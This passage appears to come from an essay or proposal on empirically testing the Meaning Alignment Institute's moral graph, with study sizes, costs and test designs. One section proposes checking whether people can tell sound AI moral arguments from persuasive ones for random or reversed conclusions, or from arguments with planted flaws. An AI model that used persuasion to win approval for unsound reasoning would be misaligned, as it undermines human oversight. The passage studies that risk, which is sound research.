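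Such a study would have to be large. If 60% of parents are satisfied with one model and 55% with another, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,530 parents per model, or roughly 4,600 for all three. User satisfaction is also another imperfect measure of wisdom, because a family may be content with advice that serves them badly in the long run.

### Edges that an AI proposes

The Meaning Alignment Institute sets three conditions for letting a superintelligent AI extend the graph. The AI's moral reasoning must be hard to counterfeit, humans must still be able to check it, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. Researchers could test all three with today's models.

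To test for counterfeiting, researchers could have an AI argue for transitions picked at random, including the reverse of each edge it rates as correct. If people accept the random transitions nearly as often as the edges the AI rates as correct, the condition fails. This is the reversed-story test with a more persuasive writer, so a graph that fails that test with GPT-4's stories is unlikely to pass this one.

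To test how well people check the AI's arguments, researchers could plant a mistake in half of them, such as a false claim about children or a consideration that disappears without explanation halfway through, and count how many mistakes people find. A person who approves of 90% of the sound arguments and 85% of the flawed ones is hardly checking them.

Testing the third condition requires comparing the first and last values in a chain. An AI could extend the graph by ten steps, with one group of people judging each step and another group judging only whether the last value is wiser than the first. If the first group accepts every step but the second group says the last value isn't wiser, the graph has drifted. Researchers could also have the AI build several chains from the same starting value. If the chains ended at very different values, that would suggest that the outcome depends on chance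 or on the AI's style.

### Which tests to run first

The cheapest tests are repeating the judgments, reversing the stories and asking the three questions, and a single online study could combine them. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid their participants, 500 people would cost $1,500 for 15 minutes each, before fees and computing. The full reversed-story test of 100 edges would need about 6,500 people at three stories each, or roughly $19,400. The Meaning Alignment Institute put the cost of collecting its global graph at $50,000, so checking every edge of the existing graph would cost less than half as much as building a new one.

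The reversed-story test would probably change the most minds if the graph failed it, because proponents could hardly defend an edge when people approved equally of its opposite. Passing would be less decisive, since people could still be expressing a shared preference or prejudice.

If the graph succeeded, the comparison of trained models would persuade more people, especially developers, because it measures what they want to improve. But it is expensive, and training a model on the graph's edges would be wasteful if a test costing a few thousand dollars could have shown they were worthless. People who worry most about shared bias would also want the historical test. It costs little to run with disguised stories, but researchers would have to agree beforehand on which past changes were mistakes.
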